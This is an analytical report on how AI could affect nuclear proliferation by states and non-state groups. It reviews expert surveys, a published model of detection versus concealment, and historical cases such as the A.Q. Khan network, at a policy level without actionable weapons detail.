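# How much AI could change the risk of nuclear proliferation: state programmes and non-state groups

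## What building a nuclear weapon takes, and who might try

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states or groups that do not have them. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The number is small mainly because a weapon needs material that is very hard to make, and the plants that make it are hard to hide. Nearly every other government has also promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. AI models that explain science, write software and plan technical work might make it easier for more states, or even a terrorist group, to acquire them.

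Most published assessments predict that AI will give modest help, mainly to actors who are already capable. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year of surveys, interviews and workshops with weapons specialists, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up programmes that have people and money and does much less for those that lack them. Most of the core nuclear questions had between 20 and 42 respondents, the majority from the United States and allied countries, so the findings are informed opinion rather than measurement.

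A minority sees more danger. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may soon replace some of the skilled people a secret programme has to recruit, while the means of catching such programmes improve only in bursts, usually after a crisis. They accept that those trying to detect secret programmes probably have the advantage today, so they disagree with the majority more about the coming years than about the present. Bajema and Zarka, who see less danger, also warn that their own assessment could soon be out of date.

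### From material to weapon

Bajema and Zarka divide a weapons programme into research, acquisition of equipment and source materials, production, weaponisation and delivery. For nuclear weapons, a simpler division into three steps is usually enough: obtaining the fissile material, turning it into a device, and getting the device to a target. Research is part of all three.

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) classes uranium as highly enriched from 20% upwards in its *Safeguards Glossary*. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel. An actor that cannot produce either material would have to divert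 it from a civilian stock, steal it or get it from someone else.

Weaponisation means turning fissile material into a working device through design, fabrication, assembly and testing. Delivery means getting the weapon to its target by missile, aircraft or some other method. A state that wants to deter an enemy needs a delivery method that is reliable and that the enemy believes will work. A group that wants only to cause terror could settle for one that is less reliable and less credible.

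An actor has to complete every stage to build a nuclear weapon, so an AI model doing well on one stage does not mean that an actor using it could build one. Good help with calculations is of little use to someone without nuclear material, and someone who has the material still has to make it into a weapon.

The stages also differ in how visible they are. As Allison and Herzog explain, enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large installations that satellites can see. Weaponisation can be done in small laboratories or spread across several. Governments and inspectors have therefore concentrated on the fissile material, which is both the main constraint on a programme and the main warning of one.

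Because of that imbalance, AI's effect on proliferation depends on which part of a programme it helps. AI that helped only with weaponisation would speed up the part that outsiders already find hardest to see, but the actor would still have to get material, and would run most of its risk of exposure in doing so. AI that made production plants smaller or less conspicuous would be more serious. Allison and Herzog think this is possible if AI is combined with advances in manufacturing such as 3D printing. Bajema and Zarka's respondents expected the same combination to improve efficiency somewhat, but doubted that it would help much with the most specialised items.

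### How much material matters

The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material at which inspectors can no longer rule out that an actor could build a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors use these figures for planning. The figures allow for losses in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses (the amounts that can sustain a chain reaction).

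The second measure concerns theft. Under the international convention on physical protection, "Category I" covers the material that matters most to a would-be bomb-maker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), from an association of AI developers that consulted nuclear security experts, puts the thresholds at 2 kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium, or 5 kilograms or more of unirradiated uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These are a quarter and a fifth of the corresponding significant quantities. The figures differ because inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how large a diversion they must be able to detect, while governments use the Category I threshold to decide which stores need their strictest protection.

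Both amounts are small compared with the holdings of a large nuclear industry, so accounting has to be exact. The IAEA estimates that converting material into the metal components of a weapon would take from about a week to a year, depending on the material's starting form. These estimates are meant to show how quickly inspectors would have to notice that material was missing. They assume that the actor has already built and tested everything else, so they don't show how long a newcomer would need.

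### The treaty, the inspectors and the guards

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It recognises only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to make or receive nuclear weapons, and accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, it keeps its right to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors at first worked mainly at sites that states declared, but the discovery of a large secret programme in Iraq in 1991 exposed the weakness of that arrangement. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that agree to it. If a state has both a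 comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, it can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. Safeguards offer credible assurance but not certainty, and they deter violations through the risk of early detection.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea has declared that it left. The other large gap is deliberate. The treaty lets members build much of the industry that a weapons programme would need, as long as inspectors can monitor it.

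Safeguards are aimed at governments, while nuclear security protects material and facilities against theft, sabotage and intrusion by anyone else. Each state is responsible for its own nuclear security, according to the IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), and the agency's guidance is not binding. The IAEA is revising its core recommendations, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) has urged member states to use the revision to strengthen them. AI companies also use "safeguards" to mean the protections built into their models, which are more clearly called "model safeguards".

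### Four kinds of actor

What AI could change depends on what an actor already has.

The nuclear-armed states have the material, the weapons and the people who build them. They can also train AI on design and test data that nobody else may see. The gain may still be small. Specialists in Bajema and Zarka's study saw limited use for AI in advanced nuclear states that have already refined their designs, although Allison and Herzog think it could open the way to new types of warhead. Helping a nuclear-armed state improves an existing arsenal but does not give nuclear weapons to anyone new. The finding that AI favours the strong is therefore of limited use in judging proliferation risk, because some of the strongest actors already have nuclear weapons. A better arsenal might frighten a neighbour into starting a programme, but the neighbour's programme would then be the one to study.

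A latent state has no nuclear weapons but has the industry and expertise to make them. Japan, with an enrichment plant and a stock of separated plutonium under safeguards, is the usual example. Such a state lacks experience of weaponisation, access to classified designs and freedom from inspection, and very often it has no wish to build a bomb. Some governments deliberately stay close to being able to build a weapon. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "hedging" for a state that builds up its capability under cover of a lawful civilian programme and puts off the decision to weaponise. The alternatives are "hiding", or building in secret, and "sprinting", or racing openly for a weapon. A hedging state that came to believe it could escape notice might start to hide.

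Less-resourced states would first have to build most of the industry and train most of the specialists. They have territory, public money, and a legal right to pursue civilian nuclear technology, which gives them a reason to hire engineers and buy equipment. Their main obstacles are cost, time, and the export controls that supplier countries apply to nuclear equipment and to many items with both civilian and nuclear uses. The difference between a less-resourced state and a latent one is a matter of degree, and a less-resourced state can become latent through a decade or two of ordinary industrial growth.

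A non-state group, meaning a terrorist, criminal or other organisation acting without a state's resources, has none of those advantages. It has no territory where it could run an enrichment plant undisturbed, and no plausible civilian reason for wanting one. Practically no such group could make fissile material, so it would have to get material made by someone else. The Frontier Model Forum's experts therefore named access to high-quality material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. Conventional weapons are also far easier to get and control, and Bajema and Zarka point out that this weakens the motive to attempt anything nuclear.

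### What AI might add

"Uplift" is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than without it. Bajema and Zarka describe the basic science of nuclear weapons as well documented in open literature, while specific design information remains classified. A model that only repeats the open literature gives little uplift to a physicist with a good library, even if its answers look alarming to a layman. It may still save a less trained person a good deal of time.

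Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" more narrowly, to mean only help for novices, and call help for people who are already skilled "raising the ceiling". The second phrase is useful for describing help that lets experts do what they could not do before, but such help is also uplift in the wider sense. Their finding that uplift is limited applies only to novices, so it does not show that AI offers little to a competent state programme.

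Much of the barrier to a beginner building a weapon is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Machinists and metallurgists have it, as do plant operators who can tell that a process is going wrong before the instruments show it. Bajema and Zarka hold that AI can write down some of this expertise and suggest fixes, but cannot replace manual skill and judgement. Allison and Herzog expect AI models to lower the barrier by guiding less experienced staff through the work. Neither paper tests its claim experimentally.

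The type of AI also matters. The public debate is mostly about general chatbots built on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best current capability. Anyone can use them cheaply. Their makers train them largely on internet text, which contains few of the details that governments keep secret, and they sometimes make confident errors that only an expert would catch. (Bajema and Zarka made that criticism in September 2025, and chatbots change from month to month.) A government can instead train a specialised model on its own curated or classified data for a narrow job, such as predicting when equipment will fail or how a material will behave. It can also adapt a general model by retraining it on such data or connecting it to a private database. Either approach takes computing power, AI engineers and, above all, the data. Nuclear-armed states have the data, and latent states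 have part of it. Less-resourced states and non-state groups will mostly have to rely on commercially available models.

Allison and Herzog concede that nobody would build a commercial model for proliferators, which is the simplest reason for expecting AI to favour the strong. But they argue that nobody needs to, because developers earn money by making general models better at mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning, and those skills are also useful to a weapons programme. If they are right, the gap between public and specialised tools should narrow with each generation of models, at least for work that depends on reasoning. Better reasoning would help less with work that depends on secret measurements.

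### Attempts, successes and interceptions

The risk that new actors acquire nuclear weapons combines three quantities: how many actors try, how often an attempt succeeds if nobody interferes, and how often somebody stops it first. Stopping can mean diplomacy, sanctions, sabotage or force, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025. As a rough formula:

Expected new possessors = attempts × share not stopped × share of those that succeed

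Suppose, using invented numbers, that four states try to build a weapon over some period, the outside world stops three-quarters of the attempts, and half of the rest succeed. The expected number of new possessors is 4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or one half. If AI made every unstopped attempt succeed, that number would double to one. It would also double if AI left the success rate unchanged but cut the share of attempts stopped from three-quarters to a half. If both happened and twice as many states tried, it would reach four, eight times the starting figure.

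In practice the three affect one another. A faster programme leaves less time to detect it. A government that thinks it will escape detection is more likely to start a programme, whether or not it is right, but one that sees no use for a bomb will not start, however easy the engineering becomes. Bajema and Zarka stress that a capability becomes a threat only when somebody decides to use it, and they think much of the writing on AI and weapons leaves out that decision.

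The two camps also focus on different parts of the formula. Bajema and Zarka's evidence is mostly about how AI affects an actor's chance of success at each stage of the work. Allison and Herzog are mainly concerned with interception, and with the states that might try to build a weapon if they no longer feared being intercepted. Even if AI adds little to any single programme's technical chance of success, as the majority expects, the danger could still grow if fewer programmes were discovered in time to be stopped.

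## The view that AI helps capable programmes and does little for the rest

The common view is that AI will make nuclear weapons programmes more efficient but will not enable actors to build nuclear weapons if they could not otherwise do so. The most detailed evidence for this view comes from a study by Bajema and Zarka, published in September 2025 by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organisation. The strength of that evidence depends on which experts they asked and how good the experts' reasons are.

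### How the study collected its opinions

Bajema and Zarka consulted experts because there are few historical cases of weapons programmes using AI, and they found much of the existing literature speculative. They began with a literature review and interviews, which they used to write a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Respondents rated statements on a scale, could add comments, and skipped questions outside their field. At a workshop, people from government, universities and industry then reviewed the findings and sketched scenarios for the near future. The forecasts look five to ten years ahead.

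The sample was deliberately weighted towards specialists who advise or support governments. They are more likely than most to know how real programmes have struggled, but there are few of them. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the core nuclear questions. If they had been chosen at random and split 60 to 40, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way for 20 people and about 15 for 42. The sample was not random, so the true uncertainty is harder to state and probably larger. The paper also summarises the answers in phrases such as "most respondents agreed" without giving the full spread, so a reader cannot tell a narrow majority from near-unanimity.

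Most respondents were from the United States or allied countries, which may also have shaped the answers. An engineer who had worked in Pakistan's programme, under foreign export controls, might rate the obstacles differently. The date also matters, because everyone answered before the AI systems of 2026 existed. Bajema and Zarka warn that nuclear experts, who are used to a slow-moving field, can become dangerously complacent about AI, and this warning applies to their own respondents.

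### What the experts expected at each stage

In research, most respondents agreed that predictive AI (specialised systems that forecast results from existing data) could help with simulations, numerical codes and three-dimensional models if it had good data. They thought generative AI, the type behind chatbots, would help modestly, and less with specialised or classified designs.

AI could help a programme manage its supply chain and, on this view, obtain some goods covertly, but it would not remove the need for those goods.

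The findings on production matter most because they concern fissile material. Respondents thought AI might help engineers run an enrichment plant more efficiently and find faults in it, but they expected scarce data and the complexity of the process to limit the benefit. AI could also predict equipment failures and automate repetitive manufacturing. None of these uses would provide a plant to a state that lacks one. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI cannot itself produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium.

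For weaponisation, the study lists better quality control and better simulations to replace some physical tests. But engineers have to check a simulation against experiments, and a state that has never tested a weapon has few results to check it against. For delivery, AI could improve the navigation, targeting and maintenance of missiles, which would help states that already have them.

Across all three weapon types, respondents expected AI to have its greatest near-term effect in planning, operational support and information operations such as disinformation. Those activities help an actor use a weapon or threaten with one, but do little to help produce it.

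### Efficiency and accessibility

Bajema and Zarka put their nuclear findings under the heading "efficiency, not accessibility". Efficiency means that a programme reaches the same result sooner or at lower cost, while accessibility means that an actor that would have failed can now succeed.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a state needs seven years to build and run its production plant and three years for design and testing. If AI halves the design and testing time and the state does one job after the other, the total falls from ten years to eight and a half. If the state does both jobs at the same time, the total may not fall at all, because it still has to wait for the plant to produce the material. A state that cannot build the plant gains nothing in either case.

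For the same reason, AI that speeds up work already under way can leave the gap between strong and weak programmes unchanged, or widen it.

The paper also claims that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme. That is hard to accept for the whole of the next decade, because the paper's own appendix lists shorter timelines, a smaller production footprint and a better chance of avoiding detection as effects of combining AI with robotics and 3D printing. All of these would lower cost or risk. The two statements are compatible only if the first describes the present and the second a possibility. The paper does say elsewhere that AI could move from improving existing processes to enabling new capabilities within five to ten years. "Efficiency, not accessibility" is therefore safest as a description of the near term.

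### Would a weapons programme use AI at all?

Bajema and Zarka question the assumption, common in writing on AI and weapons, that a proliferator would use AI. A government planning a secret programme has to choose between methods that have worked before and a new one, so it would want to know whether the old methods are good enough, how much better the new one would be, what extra staff it would need and what could go wrong. Every nuclear-armed state built its first weapon without today's AI, so the old methods can work. The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed often complained that risk analysts expect too much inventiveness from bad actors. These experts had found that most non-state groups, and many states, stay with what they know.

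More ambitious uses of AI also cost more, and building a custom model can create organisational problems. AI engineers and nuclear engineers have different training and rarely work in the same teams or institutions. A secretive programme with rigid departments could spend a long time getting them to work together.

This is a good argument against expensive custom systems but a much weaker one against general models. Engineers in a weapons programme can use a chatbot to write software or check a calculation, as engineers elsewhere do, without anyone first approving an AI strategy. The main risk would be to secrecy, because the company that runs a commercial model can monitor how people use it. A programme could avoid that risk by using open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes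 that people can use these models outside monitored environments.

The claim that old methods already work holds for the states that have mastered them, but a newcomer may know that a method exists and still fail to make it work. Good technical advice would help that newcomer more than it would help an established nuclear power. The cost-benefit argument is therefore better support for the view that nuclear-armed states might gain little from AI than for the view that a new programme would ignore it.

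### The shortage of data

Bajema and Zarka call the role of data the key insight behind their analysis. Machine learning finds rules by comparing many examples, so a model trained on too few examples, or on unrepresentative ones, gives unreliable answers. There are few historical examples of nuclear weapons work, and most of them are secret.

Commercial industry is unlikely to supply the missing data. Biotechnology companies digitise genomes for ordinary business reasons, which gives AI a lot of data to learn from. Nuclear weapons work has no comparable commercial counterpart, and the authors expect it to overlap with commercial AI much less than biology or chemistry does.

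The shortage of data affects actors unequally. A state that already runs an enrichment plant could train a model on its operating records, which a newcomer does not have. This is one of the better reasons to expect AI to favour programmes that are already ahead.

Theft and better reasoning by AI models could both weaken the argument. Bajema and Zarka note that AI-assisted hackers would have more to steal if nuclear-armed states digitised more of their design information and built AI into their weapons systems. They also accept that AI's role could expand dramatically if frontier models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology. Their argument from data is about machine learning as it stood in 2025.

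### Who can tell a good answer from a bad one

Users also need enough expertise to catch errors that a chatbot states confidently. A beginner who misses one may waste months and scarce equipment on it. Many of the experts interviewed added that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice.

The point about errors is becoming somewhat weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, describes false or invented answers as generally less common than a year earlier, although AI systems still often make mistakes in more complex tasks. More reliable models would reduce the need for an expert to check the answers, but the user would still need equipment, material and people with the practical skill to use them.

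### Which states gain most

Two of the study's findings seem to conflict over which states AI would help most. The experts interviewed believed that states with strong technical expertise and ample resources stand to gain the most. Yet the study's table of nuclear trends lists AI as having limited use for advanced nuclear states that have already optimised their designs, and the authors think it could affect countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons more.

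A state gains a lot from AI only if it can use AI well and still has much to improve, which resolves the conflict. A rich nuclear-armed state can build excellent specialised models, but its designers have already solved the main problems. A poor state just starting a programme has almost everything left to solve and few resources to solve it with. The same table entry also lists limited use for states without access to classified data, so it places the gain with states between these extremes. For biological and chemical weapons, Bajema and Zarka write explicitly that AI gives mid-level actors the greatest advantage.

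On this reasoning, latent states have the most to gain from AI among states without nuclear weapons, because they are capable and still have work left to do. This is an inference from Bajema and Zarka's findings, since they do not treat latent states as a separate group. A lack of classified data would still limit how much AI could help these states with weaponisation.

Nuclear-armed states would gain mainly in maintenance, manufacturing and delivery. North Korea, with its short record of testing, probably has more left to improve than the United States.

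States with fewer resources have more to learn but weaker tools for learning it. According to the study, AI is likely to help them search technical literature, automate error-prone manufacturing and find weaknesses in supply chains, but it would help them refine designs only if they first obtained proprietary data. AI could therefore save such a state time in the early years but still leave it with the same expensive industrial project.

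For non-state groups, the nuclear entries in the trends table cover reconnaissance, such as identifying key personnel or gaps in physical security, rather than building a weapon.

### Other assessments

Few other assessments address the same question, and some that seem to agree address a narrower one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes AI more as a possible accelerant of existing threats to nuclear sites than as a source of new ones. It also argues that physical barriers and mature security systems reduce the danger more in the nuclear field than in biology or cybersecurity. This fits the majority view, but the Forum studied theft and sabotage. Its experts left weapons development aside because they could not make much progress on it without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The agreement is also not fully independent,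 since the Forum ran its 2025 workshops jointly with the VCDNP.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a section on biological and chemical weapons but none on nuclear weapons, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bajema and Zarka. For biological and chemical weapons, it leaves open whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or enables novices. It also notes that relevant data, particularly on how states use AI, are often classified.

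The report's account of biology still gives reason not to treat Bajema and Zarka's finding about novices as permanent. In earlier experiments, people given AI did little or no better than people with only internet access at tasks resembling the acquisition of a biological weapon. A more recent experiment, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that AI helped substantially. According to the report, such studies have been small and their participants may not be typical. Biology also has far more open data than the nuclear field, and biological weapons need nothing as hard to produce as fissile material. But expert opinion about novices can go out of date quickly, and Bajema and Zarka recommend frequently testing a wide range of frontier models against a baseline.

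The closest independent support is a historical argument by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he expects AI, 3D printing and remote sensing to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: new users gain access to it, put it to use, fit it into their existing systems, and meet countermeasures from other states. A technology can fail to help at any of these stages, so wide availability reveals little about its eventual effect.

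Montgomery tests this on a case in which outside help should have worked well. A.Q. Khan, who became a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, stole plans for enrichment centrifuges from the European consortium Urenco, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, did not explain the designers' choices, and described a design Urenco had already abandoned. Montgomery cites an estimate by the researcher Scott Kemp that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for countries that designed simpler machines themselves. The trade also exposed the network's customers, because American and British intelligence penetrated the network and followed its shipments, which led to the interception of a cargo bound for Libya in 2003.

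North Korea, the network's most capable customer, got more from it than Iran or Libya because it chose a better centrifuge design and soon made the parts itself. This fits the majority view. However, North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring that test forward.

An AI model is only partly comparable to a set of stolen plans. It can answer follow-up questions, explain a design choice and suggest why something has failed, which is some of the help that Khan's customers lacked. Its advice also involves no shipment that an intelligence agency could track, but a programme would still have to obtain equipment and materials, whose shipments could be tracked.

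Montgomery is optimistic partly because supplier states tightened export controls after Iraq's secret programme was discovered, and again after Khan's network was exposed. He expects a similar response if AI makes proliferation much easier. Allison and Herzog also see a pattern of controls improving after a failure, but they worry about what a fast programme could achieve before the controls improve.

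## The view that AI could help states build weapons undetected

Allison and Herzog's main argument is that if commercial AI keeps improving steadily while detection improves only after crises, the advantage could pass from those looking for secret programmes to those running them. They published it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in September 2025, with a mathematical model of how fast this might happen, though the model's numbers deserve less confidence than the argument.

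### Why detection might fall behind

The paper contrasts technologies that help a proliferator (AI, 3D printing, computer-controlled machine tools and simulation software) with those that help detect one, such as satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases. Allison and Herzog expect the proliferator's tools to follow an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first and slowing as they approach their limits. Commercial demand drives that growth, and the companies involved mostly ignore its effect on nuclear weapons.

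Detection has improved mainly in response to crises. The United States launched its CORONA spy satellites because of Cold War anxiety, inspectors got wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, and analysts began combining trade, shipping and network data after the exposure of A.Q. Khan's supply network. Progress between crises is slow because nuclear sensors are specialised and poorly funded, governments object to intrusive monitoring, and an inspectorate has to validate a new method before relying on it. A promising algorithm can therefore go unused for years. Detection is also at a financial disadvantage, because a handful of states pay for safeguards that benefit everyone, while a proliferator can buy a general AI model at consumer prices.

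The paper overstates the contrast, because those trying to detect weapons programmes also buy from the commercial market. It mentions companies that photograph the Earth every day in high resolution, and AI that helps analysts go through the images. A safer claim is that public agencies adopt new tools more slowly than companies produce them. The three historical steps support that claim, but they were all picked because they followed a crisis, so they cannot show how much detection improved in the years between crises.

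A change in the balance between concealment and detection would also change how states behave. If detection became harder, hedging states might be tempted to start building in secret. If it suddenly improved, Allison and Herzog think a government with a programme already under way might pause, abandon the work or race openly for a weapon before anyone could stop it. They also worry that leaders will misjudge the balance, since nobody can measure it directly.

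### Can states absorb the technology?

Montgomery doubts the effect of new technology partly because states need what he calls absorption capacity to use it: money, industry, trained people, and an organisation able to concentrate on a problem and experiment. Governments that look for outside help are often those least able to use it. States transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, and he judges that the results were limited. Rulers who run a state through personal loyalty seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others, but succeed less often because they manage their programmes badly.

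Montgomery also argues that proliferators and the states opposing them keep adjusting to each other, so large changes on one side tend to cancel out. He calls this "quasi-homeostasis", a term borrowed from the political scientist Robert Jervis. He thinks AI and remote sensing at first appear to favour those trying to detect weapons programmes, but notes that machine-learning trials have had mixed results and that proliferators could use fake images and disinformation as cover.

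Allison and Herzog reply that his cases concern hardware, which is hard to copy and master. They argue that general-purpose AI is already in commercial use everywhere, so most states will have people who know how to work with it before any weapons programme needs them. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone operations. They add that AI spreads and improves much faster than earlier technologies, can pass on some tacit knowledge automatically, and might be combined with 3D printing to avoid supply chains that other governments monitor.

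The reply is convincing about the adoption of AI, since a physics institute that already uses AI for other work does not need a foreign adviser to teach it how. But the drone analogy overstates how much adopting AI would help, because a drone is most of the weapon and an AI model is only a small part of a nuclear programme. Engineers who are comfortable with AI may still work for a badly run organisation that cannot produce fissile material. The claim about tacit knowledge is also the point in dispute, and the paper supports it with general research on language models rather than evidence from nuclear work.

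The two sides' main disagreement about countermeasures is whether governments would respond soon enough. The model is meant to estimate the harm a delay could do.

### How the model works

Allison and Herzog (2025) call the model "a conceptual framework, not a forecast" in *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility*, an online version that lets users change the inputs. Its numbers follow from assumptions about technology and behaviour, and nobody has fitted them to a long record of events. The calculation has five parts.

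P stands for a proliferator's ability to avoid detection and D for the world's ability to detect. P starts at 20 and D at 50, because most specialists think detectors are well ahead today. The model uses the gap between them, P minus D, which starts at −30. A positive gap means the proliferator has the advantage. The points do not measure anything physical, such as the size of a plant or the range of a sensor.

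*Growth on the proliferator's side.* P follows a capped growth curve, in which t is the number of years and g is the growth rate:

P = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The cap of 120 represents limits that no software can remove, such as how much material a plant can process. Allison and Herzog use three growth rates. In "Limited AI", g is 0.23, which they equate with doubling every three years and base on technologies such as 3D printing. In this scenario, AI models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student. "Disruptive AI" uses 0.33, or doubling in about 25 months, close to the old rule of thumb for computer chips. "Transformative AI" uses 1.19, or doubling every seven months, which matches the pace they cite for some AI capabilities. The cap slows growth from the start, so in the Limited AI case P takes about four years, rather than three, to go from 20 to 40.

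On the detectors' side, D steps up by 5 points after three years and by 4 more after seven. The paper compares these steps to the introduction of environmental sampling and routine high-resolution satellite images.

*The chance of detection.* This depends only on the gap:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

When the detectors are far ahead, the chance of detection is close to 100%. As the proliferator pulls ahead, the chance falls towards 10% but no lower, because a defector or a mistake would expose some secret programmes however good the technology for hiding them was.

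In the basic version, states begin secret weapons efforts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years on average. This figure assumes that roughly ten technologically advanced states without nuclear weapons each have a 0.5% chance of starting in any year. The paper compares it with the four secret programmes uncovered since 1991. Leaving out the two that began earlier gives two programmes in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year.

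In a second version, the rate of attempts rises as the gap widens and can approach 0.20 a year, four times its starting value. The increase represents two or three more states deciding to try to build weapons because they expect to escape detection.

The model calculates the expected number of undetected attempts by multiplying the attempt rate by the chance of escaping detection at each moment and adding up the results over ten years. This number is an average, so unlike a probability, it can be greater than one. If attempts are independent of each other, an expected number of 0.40 corresponds to a 33% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade.

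### The Limited AI case

The proliferator draws level when P equals D. After the first detection upgrade D is 55, so the equation to solve is:

120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

This makes 5e^(−0.23t) equal to 1.18, so t is about 6.3 years. The next table uses the published equations to follow the case through the decade.

| Year | P | D | Gap | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | over 99.9% |
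| 3, after the upgrade | 34 | 55 | −21 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 6.3 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 55% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

The chance of detection falls from near-certainty in year 5 to just above the floor in year 8. The upgrade in year 7 barely helps because it raises D only to 59, and P has reached 60 by then. Over ten years the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.17, nearly all of it from the last four years.

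### Results for faster AI and better detection

Allison and Herzog also test what they call a "moonshot", a crash programme of detection research. In this scenario, D rises by 12 points after one year, 10 after three and 10 after six, and the detection curve becomes steeper. The table shows the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. Solving the same equation for each scenario gives the dates when the proliferator moves ahead.

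| Scenario | Proliferator moves ahead after | Fixed attempt rate | Opportunity breeds attempts | Better detection, fixed rate | Better detection, opportunity breeds attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

If the rate of attempts is fixed, even the fastest AI produces only a little over twice the risk of the slowest. The risk becomes alarming only when the model assumes that better opportunities also lead states to make more attempts. Transformative AI then leads to an average of 1.44 undetected attempts in a decade, or a 76% chance of at least one. The most serious result therefore depends on an assumption about how governments would react to better technology for hiding weapons programmes. The paper says the size of this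 reaction was chosen for plausibility because there is no precedent for it.

The crash programme almost removes the risk in the Limited AI case and halves it in the Disruptive AI case. It barely reduces the risk in the Transformative AI case if the attempt rate is fixed, because it delays the proliferator's lead by only about four months, from 1.1 years to 1.4. It helps more if greater opportunity leads to more attempts, but 0.90 undetected attempts would remain.

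Allison and Herzog argue that governments should pay for better detection early, since an upgrade that arrives after the proliferator has moved ahead achieves little. If AI improves very fast, they recommend that governments put more effort into controlling the technology itself and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb. In a later paper, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue that AI companies' decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

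### What produces the numbers

The fixed-rate results depend almost entirely on how many years the proliferator is ahead, because detection drops steeply once it takes the lead. Nearly every attempt fails before this crossover, and 90% escape detection after it. With 0.05 attempts a year, each year after the crossover adds about 0.045 to the expected number of undetected attempts. The decade includes 3.7 such years with Limited AI, 5.6 with Disruptive AI and 8.9 with Transformative AI. Multiplying these by 0.045 gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40, almost exactly the published results.

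The model's inputs limit how high the total can go. If hiding were as easy as the model allows from the first day, the total would be 0.05 × 10 × 0.9, or 0.45. The Transformative AI result of 0.40 is already close to that maximum, so more powerful AI could not raise it much. The result looks modest mostly because the model assumes that states start only one secret programme every twenty years, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous such AI would be. Doubling the attempt rate would double every fixed-rate result.

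The crossover date depends on starting values that nobody can measure, although the paper describes its simulations as robust to the size of the detectors' initial lead. If D began at 60 instead of 50, with the same upgrades, the crossover in the Limited AI case would move from 6.3 years to 8.3, and the expected number of undetected attempts would fall from 0.17 to about 0.08. The order of the scenarios would stay the same.

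The model's results come mostly from growth on the proliferator's side. Even under Limited AI, P quadruples in ten years, while ordinary detection improves by 18%. In all three scenarios, the detectors lose their lead without a crash programme. P also combines every kind of help in one number, so the model treats AI that speeds up design calculations the same as AI that makes an enrichment plant harder to find. The model assumes that AI progress will turn into better hiding at the same rate, so its results cannot support that claim.

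### Errors and inconsistencies

The paper's first formula for the chance of detection, Equation 2, has the wrong sign. It would make detection more likely as the proliferator pulled ahead, and would give the detectors almost no chance at the start, when they lead by 30 points. Equation 5, which adds the 10% floor, has the right sign. One appendix repeats the error and the other uses the correct form. The error affects the explanation much more than the findings, because the published results evidently come from the correct form. Working through the Limited AI case with Equation 5 gives about 0.16, close to the published 0.17. Equation 2 would have given about 0.32 for Limited AI and 0.05 for Transformative AI, reversing the published order.

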